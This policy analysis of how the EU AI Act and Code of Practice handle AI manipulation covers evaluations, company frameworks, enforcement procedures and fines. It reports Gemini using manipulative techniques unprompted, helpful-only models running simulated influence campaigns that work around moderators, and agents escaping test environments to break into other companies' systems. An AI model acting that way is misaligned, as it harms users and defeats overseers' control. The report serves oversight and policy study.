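The Code of Practice requires signatories to assess whether a model could manipulate people on a large scale, but leaves the choice of test to them. In the most detailed test published so far, Google DeepMind found that its Gemini 3 Pro model changed people's opinions and, in one subject area, what they did with small sums of money. The model sometimes used manipulative techniques even when nobody had told it to. Developers have not agreed on how manipulative a model must be for its release to be unacceptable.

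### What a test has to measure

A company can measure what researchers call its model's propensity to manipulate, which is how often the model uses techniques such as guilt or invented deadlines. It can also measure efficacy, which is whether people think or act differently after talking to the model. Neither measure shows whether the change harmed anyone. For example, a chatbot that frightens a smoker into quitting would score high on both, even though the smoker is better off.

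Propensity, or how often a model tries to manipulate people, is easy to measure because it requires only transcripts, which a company can produce in bulk before release. But a model can repeatedly appeal to guilt without convincing anyone. Measuring efficacy, or whether the model changes people's minds, requires human participants, and they may be persuaded by a good argument as easily as by a manipulative one.

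Harm is the hardest part to test. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind researchers explain that they kept the stakes below the "significant harm" in Article 5 because it would be unethical to inflict it on participants. An experiment like theirs can therefore support a case under the ban, but it can't show significant harm.

### The Gemini experiments

The researchers ran nine experiments with 10,101 people: 3,590 in the United Kingdom, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India. In each country, separate groups dealt with public policy, finance and health. The policy groups considered proposals such as letting the police use live facial recognition, the finance groups divided a hypothetical sum between a steady fund and a risky one, and the health groups chose between two food supplements.

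Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The others exchanged at least five messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as steering them towards the risky fund. For half of these participants, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative techniques, and for the other half they told it not to deceive anyone or make things up.

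Afterwards the participants gave their view again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a small bonus. The funds, supplements and charities were fictitious, but participants learned this only at the end.

| Outcome | Cards | Gemini with a hidden goal | Gemini told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched to the promoted side | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed a petition for that side | 34% | 39% | 40% |
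| Policy: donated part of their bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched to the promoted fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested their bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched to the promoted supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: gave up bonus money for a trial pack | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The switching figures include only people who started on the other side. The differences in donations and trial packs were not statistically significant, nor was the fall from 46% to 41% in health.

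Gemini had the largest effect in finance, and it changed opinions more than actions. In health, the version with only a hidden goal was no better than the cards at changing minds, and it was worse at strengthening views people already held. Participants found it repetitive and unhelpful on this subject, possibly because its safety training made it cautious. The cards were also more convincing in health, where the researchers presented them as reviews by other users.

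### Manipulation without instructions to manipulate

To measure propensity, the researchers had another AI model check Gemini's replies about policy for eight techniques, including appeals to fear, false promises, social pressure and turning people against another group. Gemini used at least one of them in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given only a hidden goal.

The second figure matters more for ordinary products. If a lender tells its chatbot to sell a particular loan and never mentions guilt or fear, the chatbot may still give some manipulative replies.

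Both figures are rough, because people disagree about what counts as manipulation. The AI judge was about 95% accurate on clear examples, but only 57% accurate against human labels on a harder set, made up mostly of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Experts agreed slightly more with the judge than with laypeople, but agreement was low in both cases.

In the policy experiments, telling Gemini to manipulate more than tripled its use of these techniques but did not significantly change any outcome. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views and actions. Attacks on another group and attempts to make people doubt those around them were associated with more change in people's views. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons. Stubborn participants may have provoked more appeals to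 fear, which would make that technique look less effective than it is.

Telling the model to manipulate made it more persuasive in health, where it won over 55% of those who had preferred the other supplement, compared with 41% for the version with only a hidden goal, a significant difference. The researchers did not count manipulative techniques in health or finance, because they had validated the AI judge only on policy. Their results still show that counting manipulative replies is no substitute for a company measuring the effect on people.

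The study also lacked a group that talked to a chatbot arguing honestly and openly for one side. Some of Gemini's advantage over the cards may come from conversation being more engaging. This gap is a minor problem under the Code of Practice, whose definition of harmful manipulation includes persuasion, but an authority applying Article 5 would need to know how much of the effect came from manipulation.

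### Tests without human participants

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that lets researchers compare models. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues' *DarkBench* (2025) tests for dark patterns in chatbots' answers. The researchers wrote prompts likely to provoke six kinds of dark pattern, including flattery and attempts to keep the user talking, and used language models to generate similar ones. They gave the resulting 660 prompts to 14 models and had other AI models judge the answers.

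A company could run DarkBench on every new version of a chatbot. The benchmark is closer to everyday consumer products than most persuasion experiments, since an assistant that flatters customers or pressures them to keep chatting is a commercial problem as much as a political one. But each test is a single prompt and answer, so it can't detect pressure that builds over a conversation. It also measures only a model's propensity to manipulate, and the models tested date from early 2025 or earlier.

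Simulated users allow longer conversations, but they can distort the results. When the Google DeepMind researchers replaced human participants with a language model, the share of manipulative replies rose from 30.3% to 64.5% when the tested model had instructions to manipulate, and from 8.8% to 22.3% when it did not. They attribute the increase mainly to differences in how real and simulated people behave in conversation.

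Anthropic tests whether a model can run a whole influence campaign. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the method, the model gets tools for a simulated social network and has to work around moderators and opponents. One scenario is a fake grassroots campaign to discourage people from voting. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has had less training to refuse harmful requests, to measure its ability without the usual refusals.

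In its 2026 system card (the report published with a new model) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version scored in the range of its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. It also cautioned that the test appears saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the top to be distinguished, and that the conditions are simulated. The test can therefore no longer show whether the next model is more dangerous. Because the conditions are simulated, a high score also does not show that a model could fool real moderators, let alone stop real people from voting.

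### What the companies' own rules cover

Manipulation has had an uncertain place in the safety frameworks that the leading developers publish.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023 tracked four categories of risk: persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits tracking to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI did not say in that announcement which of these conditions persuasion fails to meet. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

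Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI appeared to be moving persuasion from a core risk to a wider social and regulatory issue. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised another change, which ended the requirement to test fine-tuned models (those given further training for a particular purpose). This change matters for persuasion because Hackenburg and colleagues found that later training affected models' persuasiveness more than model size did.

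OpenAI returned to manipulation in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the Code of Practice and a Californian law. The framework lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk and gives election interference as an example. It has three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may deal with influence operations better than testing a model beforehand.

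Anthropic similarly included harmful manipulation, in a July 2026 overview, in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to meet legal requirements. The thresholds in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but not manipulation. Anthropic did not mention manipulation when it announced the compliance framework in December 2025, mainly in response to the Californian law. The Code of Practice is the most likely reason Anthropic added it.

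Anthropic also tests how its chatbot handles harmful requests about elections. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model gave fewer failed and borderline answers than Opus 4.8 in a new set of longer conversations. These tests don't measure how far the model can shift a voter's opinion.

Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework in September 2025. A representative told Axios (2025) that the company had developed new tests with human participants. The current version, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dates from April. A model reaches its "critical capability level" for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, and this could reasonably result in additional harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind calls this level exploratory because research on the subject is new. It recommends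 only moderate security for such models because it expects that the harm would develop slowly and that society could defend itself.

| Company | Document | Treatment of manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, April 2026 | Tracked, with one exploratory threshold |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Not tracked; left to usage rules and misuse investigations |
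| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Listed as a systemic risk, without tiers |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, as described in July 2026 | No threshold |
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, as described in July 2026 | Assessed, with tiers |

OpenAI's part of this table may soon be out of date. In August 2026, the company announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

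Meta and xAI also have safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares Meta's July 2025 version and xAI's August 2025 version with the Code of Practice. It does not include Mistral. Mistral has signed the Code, but the Code requires signatories to publish little, so the AI Office may know how Mistral tests for manipulation while the public does not.

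### Whether the tests could satisfy the Code

The Google DeepMind study comes closest to meeting the Code's requirements. It measures beliefs and actions separately, tests real people and covers three subjects in which manipulation could do serious damage. But a signatory must also show that its results are a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test, and the study does not fully show this.

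None of the 10,101 participants lived in the EU, so the findings may not apply there. Even among the countries tested, the Indian results differed significantly from the British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. The researchers conclude that companies should test a model in the places where they offer it. For the AI Office, that would mean experiments in countries such as Poland or Spain, in the local language.

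The participants were also online workers who knew they were in a study. They had no history with the chatbot and little to lose. A voter or borrower may be more careful because the decision is real, or more trusting because the same assistant has given them useful answers for a year. The experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

Testing a single conversation also reveals little about the effects of months of use. Google DeepMind's critical level concerns changes in belief "over the course of interactions", which could mean hundreds of conversations. The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that long exposure to mild political slant has little effect, but a companion chatbot that builds a relationship with the user could have a quite different effect. The Google DeepMind researchers list companionship, romance and mental health among the contexts that still need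 study. A company can't run a six-month trial before every release, but it could run one on a model already in use and apply the findings to the next model.

Companies also have to choose which version of a model to test. The Code requires tests that bring out a model's full ability, which favours a version without safeguards. Exposing participants to such a version would be hard to justify, and the Google DeepMind researchers say they could prompt the model more aggressively with simulated users than was acceptable with real ones. A company therefore probably needs to test a restrained model on people and an unrestrained one on simulated users, and allow for what each test leaves out.

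The finished product may also behave differently from the model in the study. Gemini had short instructions and its conversations were text only, whereas a shop's assistant may know what a customer has bought and speak in a friendly voice. A model provider can't test every such product, but it could test a few typical ones, including a sales assistant that earns its operator a commission.

OpenAI's preference for monitoring has some merit. A persuasive model can't swing an election without accounts, an audience and somebody to direct it, and a company may notice a thousand accounts sending similar political messages. But monitoring starts after release, while the Code requires the company to decide beforehand whether the risk is acceptable. Monitoring also works poorly when a model runs inside another company's product. Anthropic's campaign test has faults, but it shows that a developer can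 examine at least part of the risk before release.

Based only on its public framework, OpenAI does not yet meet the Code's requirement to define measurable tiers for manipulation. Google DeepMind has a tier, but its published wording does not include a measurement. Anthropic has a tier and a test, but the test may have stopped being informative just as the model reached the threshold.

### Why a threshold is hard to set

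A tier for cyberattacks can be fairly concrete, so that two companies could apply it and get similar answers. For example, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, suggests a tier for a model that succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours.

An equivalent for manipulation would first have to define what to count. When told to manipulate, Gemini persuaded 55% of its opponents in health and 49% in policy, so health looks more worrying. But its success rate was about 9 percentage points higher than the cards' in health and 18 points higher in policy, and by that measure policy looks more worrying. A company using the second measure could make almost any model look harmless by choosing a very persuasive comparison text.

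Even an agreed measure would not show how much influence is dangerous. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Those thresholds suit a biological attack, but a stolen election might not reach either. Google DeepMind's term "severe scale" could cover political harm but gives no way to calculate it. Its framework also has no lower warning level for manipulation, although it has one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Under that framework, a model that noticeably manipulates people without causing severe harm poses an acceptable risk, unless another of the company's policies applies.

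Companies can also easily change the thresholds they test against. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds to give early warning, but when a model reaches one, the company may raise the threshold if it judges the real danger to be distant. This can be reasonable when a test is too easy. But a company with a product ready to launch has a reason to find its own test too strict, and an outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

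A common reference test would reduce this discretion. The AI Office could specify the topics, the comparison text and a set of EU countries, and ask every provider to report the same measures of belief and behaviour. It could start with a threshold for closer examination, such as clearly outperforming professional canvassers, and wait for better evidence before deciding whether to set an outright limit.

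## Who enforces the rules and how a breach would be proved

The European Commission's AI Office supervises the companies behind the best-known chatbots. National authorities supervise most of the businesses and political parties that build on or use those companies' technology. The AI Office can demand data, search offices and impose large fines. To prove manipulation, an authority needs objectionable messages from a chat log, along with evidence that they were likely to change users' decisions and that serious harm was likely to follow. No authority appears to have brought such a case yet.

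### Which authority supervises which product

Article 75, as rewritten by the AI Omnibus, makes the AI Office solely responsible for two groups of AI systems. One group is systems whose model and product come from the same company or corporate group. The other is systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act. The member states' market surveillance authorities remain responsible for almost all other systems, according to the amending regulation in the Official Journal of the European Union.

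| Product | Who supervises the provider | Who supervises the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| An AI company's chatbot, built on its own model | AI Office | AI Office, because the provider and deployer are the same company |
| A designated marketplace's shopping assistant, which the marketplace built on a rented model | AI Office | AI Office, for the same reason |
| An AI company's finished chatbot, which a political party uses to answer voters | AI Office | National authority |

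ChatGPT belongs to both groups, since OpenAI makes both the model and the product, and the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. The AI Office also supervises the model used by all three products in the table, because national authorities have no powers over general-purpose models.

Two authorities supervise the party's chatbot. If the party instructs the chatbot to frighten pensioners, a national authority investigates the party, and the AI Office investigates whether the AI company should have prevented it. Both investigations would rely on the same conversations, which the AI company probably stores. The authorities have to cooperate, but could still disagree about who was at fault.

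If the party instead builds its own chatbot on a rented model and launches it under its own name, the national authority supervises the whole system. The same applies to a lender that builds an AI loan adviser on a rented model. From December 2027, a party that instructs an ordinary chatbot to win votes may also become the provider of a high-risk system, and supervision of that system would then move from the AI Office to the national authority.

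National authorities still supervise some systems even if one company makes both the model and the product. These include systems for critical infrastructure, systems for courts, and certain systems that banks provide. Systems meant to influence elections are not among them, so an AI company that built a canvassing bot on its own model would answer to the AI Office.

Central supervision has advantages for the largest chatbots because one team can study a model once, and small countries don't need their own experts to examine it. National supervision of political parties is more awkward because an authority in the party's own country has to decide whether a campaign manipulated voters, possibly while the party's opponents are in government. The Act requires these authorities to be independent and impartial, and a case against an opposition party would test whether they are.

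### From a complaint to a fine

Suppose an AI company runs a companion chatbot on its own model. Whenever users try to log off, the chatbot says it will be lonely and offers a longer conversation for a fee. One man spends his rent money on these longer conversations, and his sister complains.

The sister can complain under Article 85, which is open to any person or organisation with grounds to think that somebody has breached the Act. The complainant doesn't have to be the victim. Authorities must take complaints into account, but the article gives her no right to an investigation or to a reply by a certain date.

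A national authority with "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect a breach can ask the AI Office to assess the matter. Its request must name the company and set out the facts and the rules in question. The AI Office must then say within four months that it will use its powers or explain why it will not. If an authority sent a request on 15 January 2027 about a chatbot in the French presidential campaign, the reply could come as late as 15 May, after the election.

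The AI Office can gather evidence before it opens an investigation. It may start with a simple request for information, which the company can decline to answer, although a misleading answer can lead to a fine. It can also demand the information in a binding decision. It can order the company to provide access to the chatbot, explain how it works, and keep relevant data. The order to keep data could matter a great deal, because a company that routinely deletes old chats may otherwise delete the evidence.

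The AI Office can open a formal investigation if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. Its inspectors may enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the search is neither arbitrary nor excessive but can't review whether it is necessary. Inspectors can enter only premises in the EU. A company whose engineers all work in San Francisco may keep little evidence in its Dublin sales office, so the AI Office would depend heavily on remote inspections and binding requests.

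Before the AI Office decides against the company, it must send the company its preliminary findings and explain what measures it is considering. The company may respond and see the file, except for confidential information and the authorities' internal documents.

The company can also offer commitments at any point in the proceedings. It might promise to stop the chatbot from pleading when a user says goodbye and to cap what a user can spend in a night. If the AI Office accepts, it makes the promises binding and closes the case. It can reopen the case if the company breaks its promises, the facts change materially, or the company gave it false or incomplete information. Commitments could help users much sooner than years of litigation would. But the man who lost his rent money would have no official finding that the company broke the law, and he might need one to claim compensation.

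Without commitments, the AI Office either closes the case or makes a finding of non-compliance under the rules in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75c*. It can order the company to change the chatbot, fine the company, and charge it for the cost of the investigation. If the company doesn't obey, the AI Office can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with annual turnover of €10 billion, that is about €1.4 million a day. The company can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

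The AI Office must publish its commitment decisions and its findings of non-compliance, including any penalties. It has five years to act on a breach. If the breach is ongoing, the five years start when it ends.

A case against the lender or the party follows a different procedure. Under Article 79, the national authority evaluates the system and can give the lender or party up to 15 working days to correct or withdraw it. If it does neither, the authority can restrict the system in its own country and notify the authorities in other countries. For a banned practice, those authorities and the Commission then have 30 days to object. National law determines much of the rest, including the procedure for fines, so two parties that used the same chatbot in the same way could face different proceedings in Poland and Spain.

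### The separate procedure for models

If the manipulative behaviour comes from training, the AI Office can also investigate the model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out the procedure, which has been in force since 10 August 2026.

| | AI systems under the AI Office | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Formal right to complain | Any person or organisation | Businesses that build on the model |
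| Minimum time to answer preliminary findings | 10 working days, except in urgent cases | 21 days |
| Role of intent or negligence | Affects the size of a fine | A fine requires one or the other |
| Time limit for a fine | Five years after the breach ends | The same, but each investigative step restarts the period, normally up to ten years |

A voter who thinks a model favours one party has no formal right to complain about the model, but a lender that built a loan adviser on it does. The voter can still complain about the chatbot as an AI system, or try to interest the Act's scientific panel, which can alert the AI Office to systemic risks.

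The AI Office has very strong powers to gather evidence about models. It can demand the same access as the provider's employees, including to the model's parameters and source code. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. This is sensible, because a provider that could watch the tests could adjust the model's behaviour to suit them.

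The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous year. Many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that make them, so suitable experts may be hard to find, especially for a subject as specialised as persuasion.

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only initial evidence of a breach, but there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. Using a model to deceive voters in the week before an election might qualify, although the Commission gives no examples.

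### How high the fines can go

Article 99 sets the maximum fines for systems, and Article 101 sets them for models. The higher of the two limits in each row of this table normally applies.

| Breach | Maximum fine | For a company with turnover of €10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practice, such as manipulation | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover | €700 million |
| Model duties, such as assessing the risk of harmful manipulation | €15 million or 3% | €300 million |
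| Transparency or high-risk duties | €15 million or 3% | €300 million |
| Misleading information to an authority about a system | €7.5 million or 1% | €100 million |

Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two limits. For a shop with a turnover of €2 million, the maximum fine for a banned practice is therefore €140,000. The Omnibus extended this relief to somewhat larger companies, known as small mid-caps, except for fines over banned practices.

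The maximum fine for a political party is less clear, because the percentages apply to businesses and a party may not count as one. A party with an annual income of €2 million might therefore face a maximum of €35 million, though no authority could justify a fine close to that. Fines must be proportionate, and authorities must consider the number of people affected, the damage and whether the breach was deliberate.

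Under the two scales, a business that rents a model can face a larger fine than the company that trained it. Suppose a model has learned in training to put emotional pressure on hesitant customers, and a lender builds a loan adviser on it. The bans apply only to AI systems, so the lender can face the 7% maximum, while the model company faces at most 3%, and only for breaching its own duties. If the model is below the systemic-risk threshold, the model company had no duty to look for the problem. The lender is responsible for what it sells, but it had much less chance than the model company of discovering the cause.

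### Conversation records

An authority would first need records showing what the chatbot told people and how often. A screenshot can prove that the companion chatbot once begged a user to stay, but one example could be incidental.

The records needed to prove a breach may not exist. The Act will require automatic logs only for high-risk systems, and only from December 2027. An order to retain data can't recover conversations the company has already deleted. If a lender rents its model from another company, the lender may hold the conversations, instructions and sales records while the model company holds the technical data. It's also possible that neither has kept everything.

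Companion chats also contain some of the most private things people write. An authority would need good reasons to read a million of them. It would probably do better to take a random sample with names removed, or have software search for particular phrases. But samples can miss rare behaviour, and software that looks for replies using guilt or pressure will misclassify some of them, as the AI judge did in Google DeepMind's experiments.

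Internal documents may be more useful than the conversations. An instruction in a planning document to "mention loneliness before the upgrade offer" would be good evidence that the system was meant to distort behaviour. The authority would then need less evidence of the effect, but would still have to show that the pressure was likely to lead to harmful decisions. Employees can also help, because Article 87 extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act.

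The Commission thinks the ban covers both deliberate manipulation and manipulation that a model learned in training. Deliberate manipulation is easier to prove because it can leave planning documents. For learned manipulation, the best internal evidence would be test results that revealed the problem and messages in which staff decided to launch the model anyway.

### What users would otherwise have decided

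The company's own experiments could provide the best evidence of an effect. Businesses often show two versions of a product to randomly chosen customers and keep the one that sells more. Suppose a lender gave 10,000 customers a chatbot that mentioned eviction when they hesitated, and gave another 10,000 a chatbot that did not. In the first group 800 customers signed a loan, compared with 500 in the second. Because customers were assigned to the groups at random, mentioning eviction very probably caused about 300 extra loans.

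The same comparison can show harm. If 90 customers in the first group later fell seriously behind on their payments and only 50 in the second did, the pressure probably caused about 40 of those cases.

Nobody could tell which 300 of the 800 borrowers signed because of the pressure. Assuming the pressure deterred nobody from signing, the chance that it caused any one borrower's loan is 300 in 800, or 37.5%. This should not stop an authority from acting, since the Commission accepts sufficient signs that a system is likely to distort behaviour. But a borrower who sues for compensation could well have difficulty, because many courts would want proof that the pressure more likely than not caused that borrower's loan.

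If the company ran no such experiment, the authority has to find another comparison. It could compare sales before and after an update, but prices, advertising or the season may have changed at the same time. It could also commission its own experiment, but that would have the same limits as the model makers' tests on human participants. The authority would probably have to combine an experiment involving small sums of money, records of what real customers did, and testimony from people who say they felt unable to refuse.

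Influence on votes is harder to prove than influence on purchases, because ballots are secret and companies have no equivalent of sales records for them. An AI company might still have compared how users rated or responded to two versions of its answers about political parties. That comparison would show what the company knew about the slant in its answers, but would provide little evidence of how anyone voted.

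### Answers that outsiders never see

Every viewer sees the same television advertisement, so a regulator can watch it too, but a chatbot's answer may depend on months of earlier conversations with one user. Only that user and the company can see the answer.

Journalists and researchers can open test accounts. The Dutch data protection authority did something similar when it gave four chatbots simulated voter profiles. This method works for behaviour that appears in ordinary answers, but it works badly if a chatbot pressures only users who have mentioned debt and talked to it for six months, because a new account has no such history.

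Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. If a tester holds 500 conversations and sees no manipulation, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In a service with 10 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 60,000 manipulative ones. The calculation also assumes that the tester's conversations resemble those of real users.

Users could pool their own chat histories instead. A consumer group that collected 5,000 of them might find a pattern that no single user could see. Volunteers are unlikely to be typical, and many will have joined because they were already unhappy, so the collection would be poor evidence of how common the behaviour is. It might well give an authority enough reason to demand the company's records, though. Outsiders will probably start most cases this way, because only an authority or a court can make the company disclose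 the rest of the evidence.

### What individuals and consumer groups can do

The AI Act gives people harmed by manipulation no right to compensation. They can complain to an authority, but any fine goes to public funds. A user who wants money back has to rely on other law, such as national rules on contracts or damages.

The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what the AI did. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, believes the EU has neglected AI liability, and that other members have proposed adding liability rules to the Act.

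Consumer groups have better legal options than individuals. Article 110 of the AI Act adds the Act to the list of laws for which approved organisations can bring representative actions, which are lawsuits on behalf of many consumers. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, this article has applied since 27 July 2026. A group can ask a court to stop a practice or to order redress such as refunds.

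A group that brings one of these actions only to stop a practice doesn't have to show that any consumer lost money, or that the company acted negligently or on purpose. If a group has presented the evidence it could reasonably obtain, the court can order the company to disclose more, which could include internal experiments and conversation records that outsiders never see.

However, representative actions don't change the conditions of the bans or create a right to compensation where other law provides none. A consumer group that relies on the manipulation ban must still show that significant harm was at least reasonably likely. It would have a decent case against the companion chatbot if many users had spent money they needed for rent. Its case under the AI Act against the shopping assistant that cost 10 million people €12 each would be weak, even though collective lawsuits are meant for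 losses too small to justify suing alone.

The representative actions directive does very little for voters, because it protects consumers against traders, and a political party asking for votes is not selling anything. A civil rights group could complain about a party's chatbot under Article 85 of the AI Act, but would then have to wait for the authority to act.

### Staff and missing authorities

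Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that the AI Office has more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. The figures come from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, who said that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That expertise helps investigate a break-in, but a manipulation case would also need people who can design experiments on human behaviour.

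The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before the office's powers over models began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The unit has to cover manipulation as well as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, for every provider of an advanced model that serves the EU, wherever the provider is based.

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* describes how hard it is to find qualified people who have EU citizenship and will move to Brussels. The UK's AI Security Institute had about 250 employees in August 2025, around 90 of them technical, though it has no comparable law to enforce. The Omnibus now requires that the AI Office receive adequate resources, including enough permanent experts, but it sets no number and leaves the decision to the EU's normal budget process.

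Member states were supposed to name national authorities by 2 August 2025, but delays in doing so helped postpone the high-risk rules. Some authorities are at work, and Uuk reports that member states compared their experience of market surveillance and prohibited practices at a meeting on 18 November 2026. But where a country has no working authority, a lender or political party can use a manipulative chatbot built on a rented model with little risk of enforcement under the AI Act. The AI Office can't act against the chatbot, which is outside its exclusive responsibility, and could only examine the underlying model.

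### What the authorities have done so far

The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers over those providers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Virkkunen confirmed the requests five days later. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other providers received requests, but that the Commission did not publish a full list.

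The requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, according to a speech by Virkkunen quoted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Manipulation was not a separate topic, but answers about monitoring could help address it, since a provider that tracks how people use its model may notice an influence campaign.

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 have taken up much of the attention since then. AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and gained access to three other organisations' systems. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission asked for further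 details, including how many incidents there had been and where the EU was affected.

Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. These cases concern escaped agents, not the manipulation of consumers or voters.

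The incidents could still affect later cases on manipulation. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply because the incidents happened during research, before the companies put the models on the market. People familiar with the Commission's plans say the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk. If the Commission wins that argument, it may also be able to examine how a company dealt with signs of manipulation in its internal tests. Otherwise it may have to wait until the model is on the market.

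None of these accounts includes a case under the manipulation or exploitation bans. Some compliance vendors' websites list fines under the Act, but no official source confirms them. The AI Office has to publish its decisions to impose fines, so one would be unlikely to go unnoticed. A complaint or an early investigation by a national authority could more easily be missed.

### Whether enforcement is too slow

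Voss, who belongs to the same party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, says enforcement is "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods don't suit such a fast-changing technology. According to a *New York Times* article that Uuk also summarises, the causes are limited staff and money, along with fears that strict rules would make Europe less competitive.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists on 11 September that the Act "is fully enforced" and no longer "just a set of rules on paper", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. He added that the Commission can evaluate models, demand that companies reduce risks and, in extreme cases, have a model withdrawn or recalled. Virkkunen said in October that the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is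 Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

The Commission has a fairly good defence for not fining a model provider by December. It could not compel providers to do anything before 2 August 2026, and it sent its first requests within weeks of that date. A fine by December would have required it to gather evidence, hear the company and decide in four months, and a court might overturn a rushed decision.

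The rest of the Act is not "fully enforced", though. The high-risk rules don't apply yet. Authorities have been able to enforce the bans on manipulation and exploitation since August 2025, but there is no public sign of a case. This may be partly because few chatbots meet the bans' conditions. But authorities won't find out how many do unless they ask companies for records of conversations and sales experiments, and the requests reported so far have been about security and the monitoring of models.

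## Other EU laws that cover manipulation by chatbots

A shopping assistant that hides the fact that its rankings are paid for probably doesn't breach the AI Act's bans, but it very probably breaches EU consumer law, which doesn't require significant harm. Voters have less protection. The Digital Services Act will require OpenAI to examine ChatGPT's effects on elections, and other laws limit political advertising and the use of data about people's political opinions. A smaller chatbot that favours one party in its answers to everybody, without payment, may fall outside all these laws.

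| Law | What it adds to the AI Act | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act (strictest duties) | Yearly checks on risks to elections and consumers, audits, data for researchers | Designated services with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Mainly the Commission | Smaller chatbots, and possibly conversations without a web search |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | A ban on misleading and aggressive practices that requires no significant harm | Businesses dealing with consumers | National consumer authorities and courts | Political persuasion |
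| Political advertising regulation | Disclosure of who is behind a message, and limits on targeting | Sponsors and the companies that prepare or deliver their advertising | National authorities | Unpaid, unplanned slant |
| General Data Protection Regulation | Limits on using political opinions, and a right to compensation | Whoever decides why and how to use personal data | National data protection authorities and courts | Slant that uses no personal data |

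### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

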